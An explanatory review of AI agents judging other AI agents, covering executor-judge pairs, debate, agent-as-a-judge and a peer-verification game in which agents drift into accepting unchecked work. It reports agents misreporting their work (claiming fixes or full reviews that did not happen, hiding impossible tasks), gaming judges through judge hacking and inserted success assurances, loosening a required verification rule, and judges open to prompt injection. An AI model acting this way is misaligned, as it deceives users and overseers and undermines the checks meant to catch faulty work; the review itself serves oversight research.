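# AI agents that judge other AI agents: judge-executor pairs, debate, and what happens when the task changes

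## What executors, judges and debaters are, and why AI is used to judge AI

An AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that works through a task in many steps. It opens files, runs commands and calls other software, then returns a result with a written account of what it did. Developers increasingly use a second agent to decide whether that result is good enough. The agent that does the work is the *executor*, and the agent that rates the result is the *judge*.

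*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorded session in which a user told a coding agent that a program could not find its database tables. The agent added code to create the tables at startup and reported that they would now exist before anything looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code called a routine that discarded every database command, since each one began with a comment. The judge in this session was a person who could run the program. If a second agent were asked to score the report from 1 to 10 instead, it would see a plausible diagnosis, a real code change and a confident closing sentence. Unless it could restart the server itself, it would have no evidence against the report. Yang and colleagues compared 435 reports with the agents' own records and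 found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

The executor and the judge have different information and different rewards. The executor has seen the files, the commands and the error messages. The judge sees only what the designer of the pair passes on, which can be the final answer alone or the whole log of actions. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) reviews both kinds of system. A reward is a number attached to behaviour. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. After training, the number can still reach an agent as a message, and an agent that remembers it may act differently next time even though the model hasn't changed. The executor's reward is usually the judge's score. The judge often receives no reward, though in some experiments it receives points when its verdict turns out to be right.

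Some systems add other roles to the pair. A *critic* tells the judge what is wrong with the executor's result. In a *debate*, two agents argue against each other and the judge decides which one wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AI systems. To test whether having an opponent helps, researchers compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single agent argues for an answer unopposed.

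### Why anyone uses an AI judge

The plainest reason for using AI to judge AI is the amount of text that agents produce. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines one run in which an agent had to produce a machine-learning research paper. The main agent made 554 tool calls and handed out work to sub-agents 79 times. Together they generated almost 13 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At the common rule of thumb of three quarters of a word per token, that is close to ten million words, or about 650 hours of reading. Sub-agents generated 89% of it, and someone who read only the finished paper would see none of that work. An AI judge can label all of this text, but Pilditch and colleagues point out that it also produces more text for somebody to interpret, can overstate its confidence, and makes mistakes that can be hard to verify.

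Developers can run tests on software and use the results directly as a reward. The standard name for this is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). No program can mark a summary or a piece of advice this way, so developers still mostly train on ratings from humans or an AI judge for such tasks, according to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). Human ratings take a lot of work. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) needed about 200 person-hours to label the comments that five models had written on 366 faulty student programs.

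The remaining reason is that people may lack the ability to judge the system themselves. This problem is called *scalable oversight*, but the term has two meanings. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, used it for cases where people know how to evaluate a system's behaviour but cannot do it often. Their example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw out stray candy wrappers but put aside stray phones. It could ask the people in the office every time, but they would soon get tired of it. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used it for supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. Any competent judge that can be used often helps with the first problem, but in the second the supervisor needs help from the same system whose work it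 cannot fully assess.

Some evidence suggests that such help can work. Bowman and colleagues let people question an unreliable AI assistant while answering difficult multiple-choice questions. The people beat the assistant by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, later replaced the people with language models less capable than the ones they were judging. Such a model is called a *weak judge*, and in these experiments it stands in for a future human judging AI more capable than they are.

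*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists debate among the ways for less capable systems to oversee more capable ones, but warns that it might not scale to superhuman systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) says there is no documented case of a frontier lab using such oversight protocols in production. However, AI judges that score work without debate are already an ordinary part of training.

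### Ground truth, and two ways to be wrong

To tell how good a judge is, researchers compare its verdicts with correct answers from outside the agents, which they call *ground truth*. These answers may come from human experts, hidden tests, or the state of a database. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer a $686 refund has gone to their card, while the database has no record of one.

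Against ground truth a judge can make two kinds of mistake. Approving work that is wrong or undone is a *false acceptance*, and turning down good work is a *false rejection*. The usual summary, the share of verdicts that match the truth, adds the two together, and this can hide nearly everything a supervisor wants to know. Here is an invented judge with 100 results in front of it:

| | Judge approves | Judge rejects | Total |
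|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Work is good | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Work is bad | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

The judge assesses 80 of the 100 results correctly, approving 76 good ones and rejecting 4 bad ones. But it also approves 16 of the 20 bad results. It scores 80% almost entirely because most of the work was good, and a judge that approved all 100 results without reading them would get the same score.

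The approval rate misleads as well. Let θ be the share of results that are good, q₁ the chance that the judge approves a good one, and q₀ the chance that it rejects a bad one. The expected approval rate is then

θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

With θ = 0.8, q₁ = 0.95 and q₀ = 0.2, this comes to 0.92, so an executor that is right 80% of the time appears to be right 92% of the time. Whether a judge overrates or underrates an executor depends on how accurate the executor is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, whose approval rate is too high for any executor that is right less than 75% of the time and too low for any that does better. The judge in the table overrates any executor that is right less than about 94% of the time.

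Real judges can look much like this one. Jain and colleagues had 14 models judge the comments on student programs. Most recognised over 96% of the valid comments but under 25% of the invalid ones. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge with exactly those two rates would agree with the human experts about 91% of the time, while the rubber stamp would agree 92.5% of the time. The models dated from 2025 or earlier and were tested on a single kind of task, so the rates may not carry over to current judges, but the arithmetic still applies. More refined measures of agreement don't remove the problem either. On rating-scale data, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that uncorrected judge scores can still cause statistical tests to find differences between systems where none exist. For most measures, the risk was still high at an agreement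 of 0.90 and went away only above 0.99.

### When the judge's score becomes the reward

A judge's mistakes matter more when developers use its scores to train the executor, not just to measure it. This is called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, or RLAIF. *Constitutional AI* (2022) is an early example, and one of its aims was to explore simple ways for AI systems to help supervise other AI systems. The model writes two answers to the same request, and an AI evaluator picks the better one. Developers then train the model on these choices, either directly or through a second model that has learned to predict them.

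The danger is *reward hacking*, which means raising the score without doing the task better. Amodei and colleagues imagined that their cleaning robot, rewarded for an office free of visible mess, might switch off its own vision. When the reward comes from a judge, the executor can raise its score by exploiting the judge's errors, which is *judge hacking*. The 16 bad results that the judge approved in the table represent a fixed error rate when someone is only measuring the judge. In training, however, the executor produces many variants and the algorithm reinforces the ones that score well, so bad work of the kind this judge approves becomes more common. The judge's accuracy, measured beforehand on ordinary work, then no longer applies.

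*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) shows this happening to an executor trained against a judge without an opponent. Its reward rose while its answers became less accurate, and the judge's verdicts agreed less with the ground truth. A model can fool a judge with a very simple trick. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model meant to predict what a software environment will return, which learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions. This raised the judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate.

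### What a high rating can hide

The obvious case is wrong work, such as the database repair. In a session from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a developer asked an agent to re-verify a feature item by item, and the agent answered that all 10 tasks were in place. When the developer then tried to add an IP address, the program failed because a database column was missing. Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that agents took back after a user challenged them, and found that 69% overstated what the work had achieved, sometimes alongside real edits and passing tests.

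Agents can also skip work altogether. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files small enough for each model to take in whole. A file counted as touched if the agent saw a single distinctive line from it, yet in 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent left at least one file untouched. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final response either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. The agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had touched every file. An agent that skips a file and claims a full review can still report correct findings, but its account of how it reached them is false.

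Unchecked approval is easiest to overlook when the work is correct. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies two agents that each solve a task and then judge the other's answer. An agent may accept an answer only after receiving the other agent's complete work log. Logs typically run from 3,000 to 17,000 characters, but the agents can exchange only about 1,000, so the rule permits only rejection. The agents come to accept anyway, and most of these acceptances are correct because the other agent is right in 87% of rounds. Approval without the required evidence is called *unverified acceptance*, whether or not the work is right. Such a judge scores well when its verdicts are compared with ground truth, even though it would have approved the wrong answers in the other 13% of rounds just as readily.

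Executors have a similar problem. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls it "corrupt success" when an agent completes a task by breaking the required procedure. Advani cites the paper's estimate that 27 to 78% of the successes on one benchmark involved a violation. An outcome check can expose wrong work, but somebody has to read the log to find skipped steps or a missing check.

### What it means for the task to change

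All of these rates belong to particular tasks, and a change of task can mean several things.

The new task may be a different kind of problem. Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped a judge that could not see the article the debaters were quoting from. When the judge and debaters had the same information, a weak judge gained little or nothing from debate compared with answering alone. Advani found that false claims of success made up 45 to 48% of agents' failures in airline and retail customer service tasks, but only 3% in telecom, where a simulated user could check the state of the system independently. This suggests that independent checks help, but telecom was the only domain that had them, it produced just 15 false claims, and it may have differed in other ways.

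The rule or the reward can also change while the problems stay the same. Luo and colleagues reworded the acceptance rule, and separately halved and doubled the message limit, to see whether agents trained under the original conditions would still insist on the log. A designer could instead reward the judge for having evidence rather than for guessing right. The partner can change too, as when Luo and colleagues paired a trained agent with an untrained one that accepts work without the log.

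Finally, the task may be impossible as given. Smyth and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which Guo and colleagues gave agents tasks with broken tools, missing files or decoy sources, and found that agents would conceal the obstacle and report success. An agent in that situation should report that the task cannot be done, but a judge that gives points only for completion will score that report below a convincing fake.

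## How an executing agent and a judging agent are connected

To mark down a convincing fake, a judge must be able to tell it from real work. Whether the judge can do this depends mostly on how the designer has connected it to the executor.

### One cycle, from request to verdict

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a small customer-support desk where every stage of the cycle is easy to see. The cycle starts with a task specification, which consists of a customer's refund request and a written procedure for the executor to follow. The executor must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for the item and check whether the order is eligible. It must then refund exactly the authorised amount, or escalate the case if the order isn't eligible, and send a reply.

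The executor works through this with seven tools, including one that looks up orders and one that issues refunds. The software doesn't enforce the procedure, so the refund tool will issue a refund even if the agent never checked whether the order was eligible, just as a real payment system would. Each step adds the agent's stated reasoning, the tool call and the tool's output to a log, which researchers usually call a *trajectory* or a *trace*.

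After the executor replies, the system sends the judge either the whole log or only the customer's request and the reply, depending on the version of the desk. In both versions, the judge returns a verdict on whether the run was faulty, a confidence level and a written reason. The judge with the log also names the step that went wrong. In other systems, the judge gives a score or chooses between two results.

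The judge's verdict can block a refund or a code change, go back to the executor as advice, be stored in an agent's memory, or serve as a training reward. The same mistake by the judge does different damage in each case.

### The final answer or the whole log

Passing only the final answer to the judge uses few resources but lowers its accuracy, and Mohammadi measured by how much. The test set contains 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, each made by introducing a single fault into a correct run. In 200 of the faulty runs, including some that issued a refund without checking eligibility, the reply to the customer was identical to the one in the correct run. A judge that saw only the request and the reply still flagged between 34% and 76% of these runs, depending on the type of fault.

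The judge saw exactly the same text for the faulty run and the correct one, and it flagged the correct runs just as often, so its flags on the faulty runs can't be partial detection. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the flag rate on the correct runs from the flag rate on the faulty runs made from them, which gives zero for these 200 faults.

The same model, given the full log and told to check each step, flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones. When it still had the full log but was asked only about the reply, the difference between its flag rates for faulty and correct runs fell from 1.00 to 0.69. The judge that checked the steps also mostly missed problems in the reply. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to the reply in 50 runs. The judge caught one of these promises every time, but caught the other three in only one of 42 runs. A designer who wants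 both the steps and the reply checked apparently has to ask for both, and even that may not be enough. These results come from small open models judging a scripted executor with one fault per faulty run, and an even smaller model flagged every correct run it judged.

Even when a judge has the log, what counts as evidence remains unsettled. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking whether agents follow required procedures, a judge received the question, the full tool log and the answer, and decided whether the log supported every factual claim. The judge found 6.4% of 1,917 answers fully supported, while the framework's own measure of grounding passed 20.9%. The two agreed on 77.6% of answers, compared with about 75% expected if each had approved answers at random at those rates.

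It also matters who writes the log. *AgentVidBench* (2026) tests agents on questions about videos and has a judge score their logs without seeing the answer key. Runs that ended in the right answer scored 0.47 higher than runs that didn't. But someone who already knows the answer can write a log afterwards that includes all the required evidence, and a judge that sees only the log can't reliably tell it from a real one. It is safer for the software that runs the tools, rather than the executor, to record the log.

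### Reading the work or checking it

Even an accurate log leaves things out, such as how a finished document looks on screen. The alternative is to make the judge an agent too, so that it can open files, run tests or query a database. Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) named this arrangement in *Agent-as-a-Judge*. They wrote 55 AI-development tasks with 365 requirements in total, for example that a script save its images at a certain resolution in a certain folder. Three coding systems, all running on GPT-4o, attempted the tasks. Three human experts then checked every requirement, first separately and then together until they agreed, which took 86.5 hours in total.

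The agent judge could map a project's files, find the one a requirement referred to and read it. The comparison judge only read what it was given. The table shows how often each of them agreed with the experts' joint verdict, with and without a log of the coding system's actions:

| Judge | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reads only, no log | 84% | 65% | 60% |
| Reads only, with log | 69% | 72% | 71% |
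| Agent judge, no log | 89% | 84% | 90% |
| Agent judge, with log | 92% | 87% | 90% |
| Average single expert | 89% | 85% | 86% |

The agent judge did about as well as a single expert. The reading judge agreed with the experts on 60% of the OpenHands requirements, but a judge that rejected everything would have agreed on 57%, because the experts found that OpenHands had met only 43%. The reading judge passed just 11%. Its 84% agreement on MetaGPT is also close to what rejecting everything would have scored, which is 78%, because MetaGPT met only 22% of the requirements. False acceptance is the more worrying error for oversight, but a judge that can't find the evidence may just as easily reject good work.

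Zhuge and colleagues also added the judge's abilities one at a time and tested it on OpenHands. Agreement was 65% when the judge could only ask whether a requirement was met, 76% once it had a map of the project, 82% when it could also read files and 90% when it could also locate the relevant ones. Adding a memory of earlier verdicts made the judge worse, because one wrong verdict led to others, so they left the memory out of the best version. The full evaluation cost about $31 and took two hours. The reading judge cost almost as much but finished in 11 minutes.

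These projects were only a few hundred lines long, and many kinds of agent judge have appeared since. The January version of *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) sorted them by how autonomous they are. Some follow a fixed sequence of checks, others choose each check based on the result of the last, and a few revise their own criteria as they go. The survey presented these developments as a move towards more robust judging.

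By the November version, You and colleagues no longer counted a system as an agent judge just because several models voted. At least one step had to gather evidence, verify a particular point, or reconsider a judgment in light of another check. They compared five such judges with three ordinary reasoning models trained to judge answers, and found that the agent judges were not consistently better. On JudgeBench, which asks which of two answers is correct, the best agent judge scored 66.7% and the best ordinary one 67.7%. The other four agent judges scored between 45% and 52%. The underlying models differed, though, and a benchmark of finished answer pairs gives a judge little to inspect.

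In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested judges on tasks that gave them plenty to inspect. They collected 516 runs on 155 tasks involving web research, files, databases and office software. For all tasks except web research, they replayed the executor's actions to restore the computer to the state the executor had left it in, then let the judge inspect it. They scored the judges by F1, which combines the share of approvals that are correct with the share of good results that get approved. A judge that approved everything would score 67 out of 100 on a set that was half good and half bad.

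With tools, GPT-5-mini's score rose from 59 to 72 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64 to 77. The gains were largest on presentations, at 31 and 25 points, and smallest on one kind of database task, at 2 and 6. This makes sense if tools help most when the log describes the result poorly. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75 by reading alone, higher than GPT-5-mini with tools, so tools didn't make up for every difference between models. More reasoning didn't reliably help either, since GPT-5-mini did better at medium effort than at low or high. These models are about a year old, so the difference between reading the log and checking with tools is more informative than the scores themselves.

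A judge with tools can also go wrong in new ways. You et al. point out that it may check the wrong claim, misread what a tool returns, or obey instructions planted in the material it is examining (*prompt injection*). It may also alter what it is inspecting. The judges in Shi et al.'s office tasks worked on a restored copy, which at least protects the original.

### One verdict, or one for each step

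A single verdict on a long run can leave a developer knowing that it failed but not where. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing judges, has a judge assess each call to the executor's model separately. The judge gets what the executor had at that moment and nothing from later steps or from its own earlier verdicts. A live guardrail is in the same position, because it has to stop a bad action before anyone knows how the run will end. The verdicts can also serve as rewards for individual steps. However, because the judge can't use hindsight, it may miss that a step that looked sensible at the time ruined the rest of the run.

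*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) gives the judge the executor's whole run at once, so it can assess each step with hindsight. The executors operate a computer through the screen, sometimes for hundreds of steps. For each step, the judge has to work out which subgoal the executor was pursuing, whether that subgoal was achievable at that point, and whether the step made progress. One request can contain hundreds of screenshots and take up 500 megabytes, and the researchers got this to work only with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Designers who want detailed verdicts on long runs may therefore have few judges to choose from.

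### Who judges whom

In most pairs, only one agent judges the other. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues described earlier, each agent judges the other's work, so the two can settle into trading approvals. A one-way judge has no reason to trade because it doesn't need the executor's approval, but no one checks its judgments either.

The two roles can also run on the same model. This is convenient, but a judge may favour its own model's work, so *AgentLTL* used a judge model that none of its executors ran on. Changing the judge doesn't necessarily change the results much. In *AgentVidBench*, the difference between judge models was only about a fifth of the difference between right and wrong runs, and the ranking of the systems stayed nearly the same. This agreement is some evidence for the ranking, but the judges could also agree because they share a blind spot.

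### When the verdict blocks the work

A judge that can block an executor's work before it reaches the customer needs a very low rate of false alarms, because most work is usually fine. If 5% of the cases at Mohammadi's support desk were faulty, only 9% of those the reply-only judge blocked would have a fault, and staff would probably soon learn to approve blocked cases without checking them. The judge that checked each step raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but that is too few runs to show that such a judge is ready for real customers. Its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%, and then, with 5% of cases faulty, only 55% of its blocks would be justified.

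### When the verdict comes back as advice

Many systems send the judge's criticism back to the executor and ask it to try again, which works well if the judge is right. Ming, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge*, studied what happens when the judge is wrong. They varied the judge's intent and its knowledge. A *hypercritical* judge objects to every answer, and a *malicious* one objects only to correct answers. Some judges had only stock phrases, others could invent plausible studies and statistics, and the best equipped quoted real web pages. In the main experiments, they used the same model as executor and judge. They instructed the executor to examine the criticism and revise its answer only when warranted.

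Stock phrases alone were enough to do damage. When a judge told GPT-4o that its answers looked wrong, without giving any reason, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 96.5% to 76.0%. Invented evidence was worse. Since the malicious judge objects only to correct answers, the drop in accuracy gives the share of correct answers that the executor abandoned. The table shows this share after one round of criticism containing fabricated studies and statistics, calculated from the accuracies that Ming and colleagues report:

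| Executor | School science (ARC-Challenge) | Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 30% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 31% | 55% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 27% |
| o4-mini | 3% | 15% |

The last two are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering, and they kept far more of their answers. All five models date from April 2025 or earlier, so current executors may well be harder to mislead. But even the most resistant model abandoned its answers about five times as often on the harder questions, where an executor is most likely to need a judge.

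Qwen2.5's accuracy on the school questions fell from 68% to 60% when the more capable GPT-4.1 replaced Qwen itself as the hypercritical judge. Constant criticism did help GPT-4o correct 71% of its wrong answers on those questions under one hypercritical judge, but it had initially got only 3.5% of the questions wrong, and its overall accuracy dropped to 64%. Over four rounds of criticism, GPT-4o and Qwen often switched back and forth between right and wrong answers, so the final answer depended on when the exchange stopped.

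Judges that quoted real web pages had the largest effect, and most of the stronger models lost more than half their accuracy. This result is harder to interpret because Ming and colleagues kept only questions for which a search had repeatedly found support for a different answer. For example, the official answer to one question about which product can be made from petroleum is plastic bottles, but the judge cites the petroleum products used in making aluminium cans. An executor that changes its answer here is less foolish than one that believes an invented study. It could say that more than one answer is defensible, but even when the instructions allowed this, no model did so in more than 27% of cases.

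### When the verdict becomes a reward

*ParaAgent* (2026) trains agents to carry out several actions in parallel, with part of the reward coming from an AI judge. The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on 100 reference runs and found 89% agreement on quality, 83% on faithfulness and 81% on usefulness. They conclude that the judge is reliable enough for training, but they measured agreement on a fixed set of runs, and it could fall during training if the agents learn to exploit the judge (judge hacking).

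### How often checking fails in working systems

The experiments so far mostly isolate one weakness at a time, but *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines failures in complete systems of cooperating agents. The latest version covers 1,642 logs and sorts the failures into 14 types. Three of these concern the end of the cycle: stopping too early (6.2% of failures), missing or incomplete verification (8.2%), and incorrect verification (9.1%).

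Together these account for a little under a quarter of the failures. Most failures therefore began elsewhere, for example when an executor ignored its instructions, though a good final check might have caught some of them. Many of the systems had a verifier, but its checks were superficial. ChatDev is a system in which agents play roles in a software company. When Cemri and colleagues added a check against the task's overall goal, ChatDev's success rate rose by 15.6%.

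The agents in these systems shared a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that each keep private information, and it divides verification failures more finely. One category is relying on another agent's unchecked confirmation. Another is "detection without consequence", in which an agent finds the problem but nothing happens as a result. A better judge would not help with the second, because the fault lies in what the system does with the verdict.

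### A judge that steers and scripts that decide

A poor judge can do less damage if it guides the work but does not certify the result. *Mimosa Framework* (Legrand, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for scientific computing that takes this approach. A model designs a team of agents for a task, choosing their instructions, their tools and who passes results to whom. The team does the task, and a judge rates the run from 0 to 1 on whether it met the goal, how well the agents collaborated, the quality of the output and the plausibility of the answer. The run's score is the average of these four ratings. The designing model then makes one change to the team and runs the task again. It keeps the new team only if the score went up, and it stops after ten rounds or when the score reaches 0.9.

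The judge has no correct answers to compare with, so it can reward an answer that is plausible but wrong. Separate scripts determine whether the task was solved. They compare the output with reference results, without using the judge's score. On 102 data-analysis tasks taken from published papers, repeated revision raised the success rate of teams running on DeepSeek-V3.2 from 32.4% to 43.1%. With GPT-4o, the rate rose from 18.6% to 21.6%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it fell from 31.3% to 30.3%, while the cost per task more than tripled.

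The system keeps a new team only when the judge prefers it, so the judge's score for the team it keeps can never go down. That score alone gave no sign that revision had failed to help Claude Haiku. The scripts' results showed the failure, although with one run per task, a change of a single task means little. Legrand and colleagues used the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, to design and judge the teams, and they have not yet measured how closely its scores follow real success from one task to the next. The gains with DeepSeek suggest that the judge was right often enough to be useful there. On a task with no script to check the answer, the judge's score would be the only evidence of improvement.

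## How two agents come to approve each other's work without checking it

The judge in that system gains nothing by giving a high score. But when two agents rate each other, each one's reward depends on the other's rating, and both may get more reward if neither checks the other's work carefully.

### An invented game where idling pays best

Suppose two agents work alongside each other for many rounds. In each round, an agent either spends 3 points to do its task or idles and spends nothing. It then rates the other agent's work 10 or 0, and it can spend 1 point to read the work first. Its score for the round is the rating it receives minus the points it spent. For an AI agent, the points spent could stand for a charge on the tokens it uses.

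| What both agents do | Rating received | Points spent | Pay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Work, read, rate honestly | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Idle, read, rate honestly | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Idle, read nothing, rate each other 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Both agents earn the most when neither makes any effort. In a single round, an agent has no reason to give a 10, because the rating it gives doesn't affect its own reward. But if the rounds repeat, it can have one. Suppose each agent gives a 10 as long as it received a 10 in the previous round, and otherwise gives 0 forever. Then an agent that gives a 0 now gains nothing and loses 10 points in every later round.

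The arrangement can last even if there is a bonus for honesty. Suppose the designer awards an agent 2 points each time it gives idle work a 0. An agent that breaks the arrangement gets 12 points this round, but after that the two give each other 0 and earn only the bonus. If δ is the chance that another round follows, keeping the arrangement is worth 10/(1 − δ) and breaking it is worth 12 + 2δ/(1 − δ), so keeping it is at least as good whenever δ is 0.2 or more. If both agents knew which round was the last, each would take the bonus in that round, then also in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Agents who don't know when the interaction ends can't reason backward this way. A debate is meant to avoid this problem by making one agent's win the other's loss.

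People who rate each other do something similar. eBay used to publish each rating immediately, so the second person to rate could react to the first rating. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, examined about 700,000 transactions from that period. The two sides' ratings correlated at 0.88 when the seller rated second, but at 0.35 when the buyer did. In over 70% of the cases where only the buyer complained, the buyer had waited for the seller's positive rating first, presumably because sellers tended to return a bad rating. RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for contracts, switched in 2005 to hiding each rating until both were in or the deadline had passed. The correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.21, but programmers received fewer ratings. Hiding the ratings would not help in the invented game, because each agent can work out the other's rating from its own pay.

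Some ground truth would help. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, studied schemes that reward students for grading each other's essays by comparing their grades with those of other students. Honest grading can be stable under such a scheme, but so can grading by something easy to see, such as the length of the essay. If nobody else reads the essays, a student gains nothing by reading them. Gao and colleagues proved that no scheme of this kind can guarantee that honest grading gives everyone the highest reward, unless the designer already knows how honest grades would be distributed. They propose instead that a teaching assistant grade a few essays. Students get a larger reward for agreeing with the assistant on those, and a fixed reward for the rest. This needs fewer trusted grades than combining the assistant's checks with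 any of the comparison schemes they examined.

Spot checks motivate a rater to read the work only if a guess made without reading is likely to be wrong. Suppose a rater earns 10 points for matching a trusted check, loses 1 point for reading, and always finds the right answer by reading. If half the work is good, reading earns an average of 5 extra points per checked result, so it is worthwhile when the designer checks more than one result in five. If 87% of the work is good, a rater who approves everything already matches 87% of the checks. Reading then earns only 1.3 extra points per checked result, so the designer would have to check more than three quarters of the results.

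The agents that Luo and colleagues studied are right 87% of the time, and checking every verdict against the truth doesn't make them insist on seeing the log.

### The peer-verification game

Two copies of the same model play ten episodes together. In each episode, each agent first uses tools to solve its own task, which involves analysing code, extracting records or searching data, and the software keeps a raw log of the agent's tool calls. The agents then exchange five rounds of messages of at most 200 characters each, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. Under the rule described earlier, an agent must not accept work without the complete log, which is always too long to send in these messages.

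Afterwards, the software shows both agents their reward and which verdicts were wrong. Each agent then writes a short private note about why it earned that reward, and the note stays in its memory for later episodes.

Let v be an agent's verdict on the other's work, 1 for accept and 0 for reject, and let y be 1 if an agent's own answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. For agents A and B, the reward in each episode is

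R = 10 × (1[v_A = y_B] + 1[v_B = y_A]),

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. So each verdict that matches the truth adds 10 points, and nothing in the formula depends on the log. The instructions do tell the agents to maximise their reward "while complying with the current verdict policy", but no points depend on complying.

An agent without the log has to decide without knowing whether its partner is right. If the partner is right with probability p, the agent earns an average of 10p points for the verdict if it accepts and 10(1 − p) if it rejects. With p = 0.87, that is 8.7 points for accepting and 1.3 for rejecting, so an agent that follows the rule by rejecting earns 7.4 fewer points per episode. Accepting earns more whenever the partner is right more than half the time.

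In the invented game, the idle agents needed each other's 10s. Here, an agent earns more by accepting whatever its partner does, so the two can end up approving each other's work without trading favours.

### Why a penalty for mistakes doesn't scale

A designer might try to fix this by punishing acceptances that turn out to be wrong. Luo and colleagues work out how large the penalty would have to be. On a simpler scale, let a correct verdict earn +1 and a wrong one −1, and let a wrong acceptance cost a further λ. Without the log, the expected rewards are

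accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)

reject: (1 − p) − p

and accepting pays better as long as

λ < (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

With p = 0.87, the right-hand side is 1.48/0.13, or about 11.4. A wrong acceptance would need an extra penalty of more than 11 times the reward for a correct verdict before rejecting became the better choice. The same formula gives the penalty for other levels of accuracy:

| How often the partner is right | Extra penalty needed |
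|---:|---:|
| 60% | 1 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 87% | 11.4 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

The penalty applies only when the partner makes a mistake, so it must be larger when mistakes are rarer. As agents improve, a penalty that used to work will therefore stop working. To set it correctly, the designer would have to know p in advance, but p varies between tasks and changes during training. A very large penalty would also cause a problem, because a few rare mistakes would dominate the rewards the algorithm learns from.

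Removing the reward may not help either, since *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports that such agents keep accepting unchecked work after the reward stops.

### How the private notes loosen the rule

The agents know the rule at the start. In Luo and colleagues' tests with the open model Qwen3.6-27B, no agent accepted work without the log in the first episode. More than half had done so by the third episode, and all had by the sixth.

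One agent rejected its partner's work in the second episode, and the software marked the verdict wrong. In its private note, the agent recalled that the rule required the complete log, but added that "given the technical constraints, I should interpret this as needing sufficient evidence". In the next episode, its partner answered "bug" to a question about code. The agent accepted this as a valid kind of answer and mentioned that the software had marked its earlier rejections wrong.

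This was the usual route. The software marked 91% of the untrained model's rejections as wrong. After such feedback, 78% of the agents' notes relaxed the rule, and 72% of those led to an acceptance without the log in the next episode. When the note didn't relax the rule, 9% of agents accepted in the next episode. After an agent accepted and received the points, it accepted again in the next episode 98% of the time.

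The notes may cause the acceptances, but the same model writes the note and gives the verdict, so a note could also just record a change that was already under way. Luo and colleagues identified the relaxing notes by keywords, a fairly crude method. A better test would be to rewrite the notes, keep everything else the same and see whether the verdicts changed.

### Is this really collusion?

These agents don't seem to need an agreement to approve each other's work without checking it. The best evidence comes from pairing an untrained agent with one that Luo and colleagues had trained to insist on the log. If the untrained agent had been trading approvals, it should have accepted less often once it got few in return. It accepted without the log in 69.0% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when its partner was also untrained, a difference well within the margin of error.

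The game's designer is also partly to blame. The software gives the agents a rule, then marks them wrong whenever they follow it and their partner was right. An agent can always obey by rejecting the work, but it can't approve good work without breaking the rule, and most of the work is good. A new employee treated this way might well decide that nobody cared about the rule.

Someone relying on these approvals would still be no better off than if the agents had agreed to cheat. The untrained model gave 200 verdicts when the log could not be sent, and in 26 of those cases the partner's answer was wrong. The agents accepted 21 of the 26 wrong answers (81%) and about 71% of the correct ones. The gap between the two rates means little with so few wrong answers, but there is no sign that the agents could tell correct answers from wrong ones.

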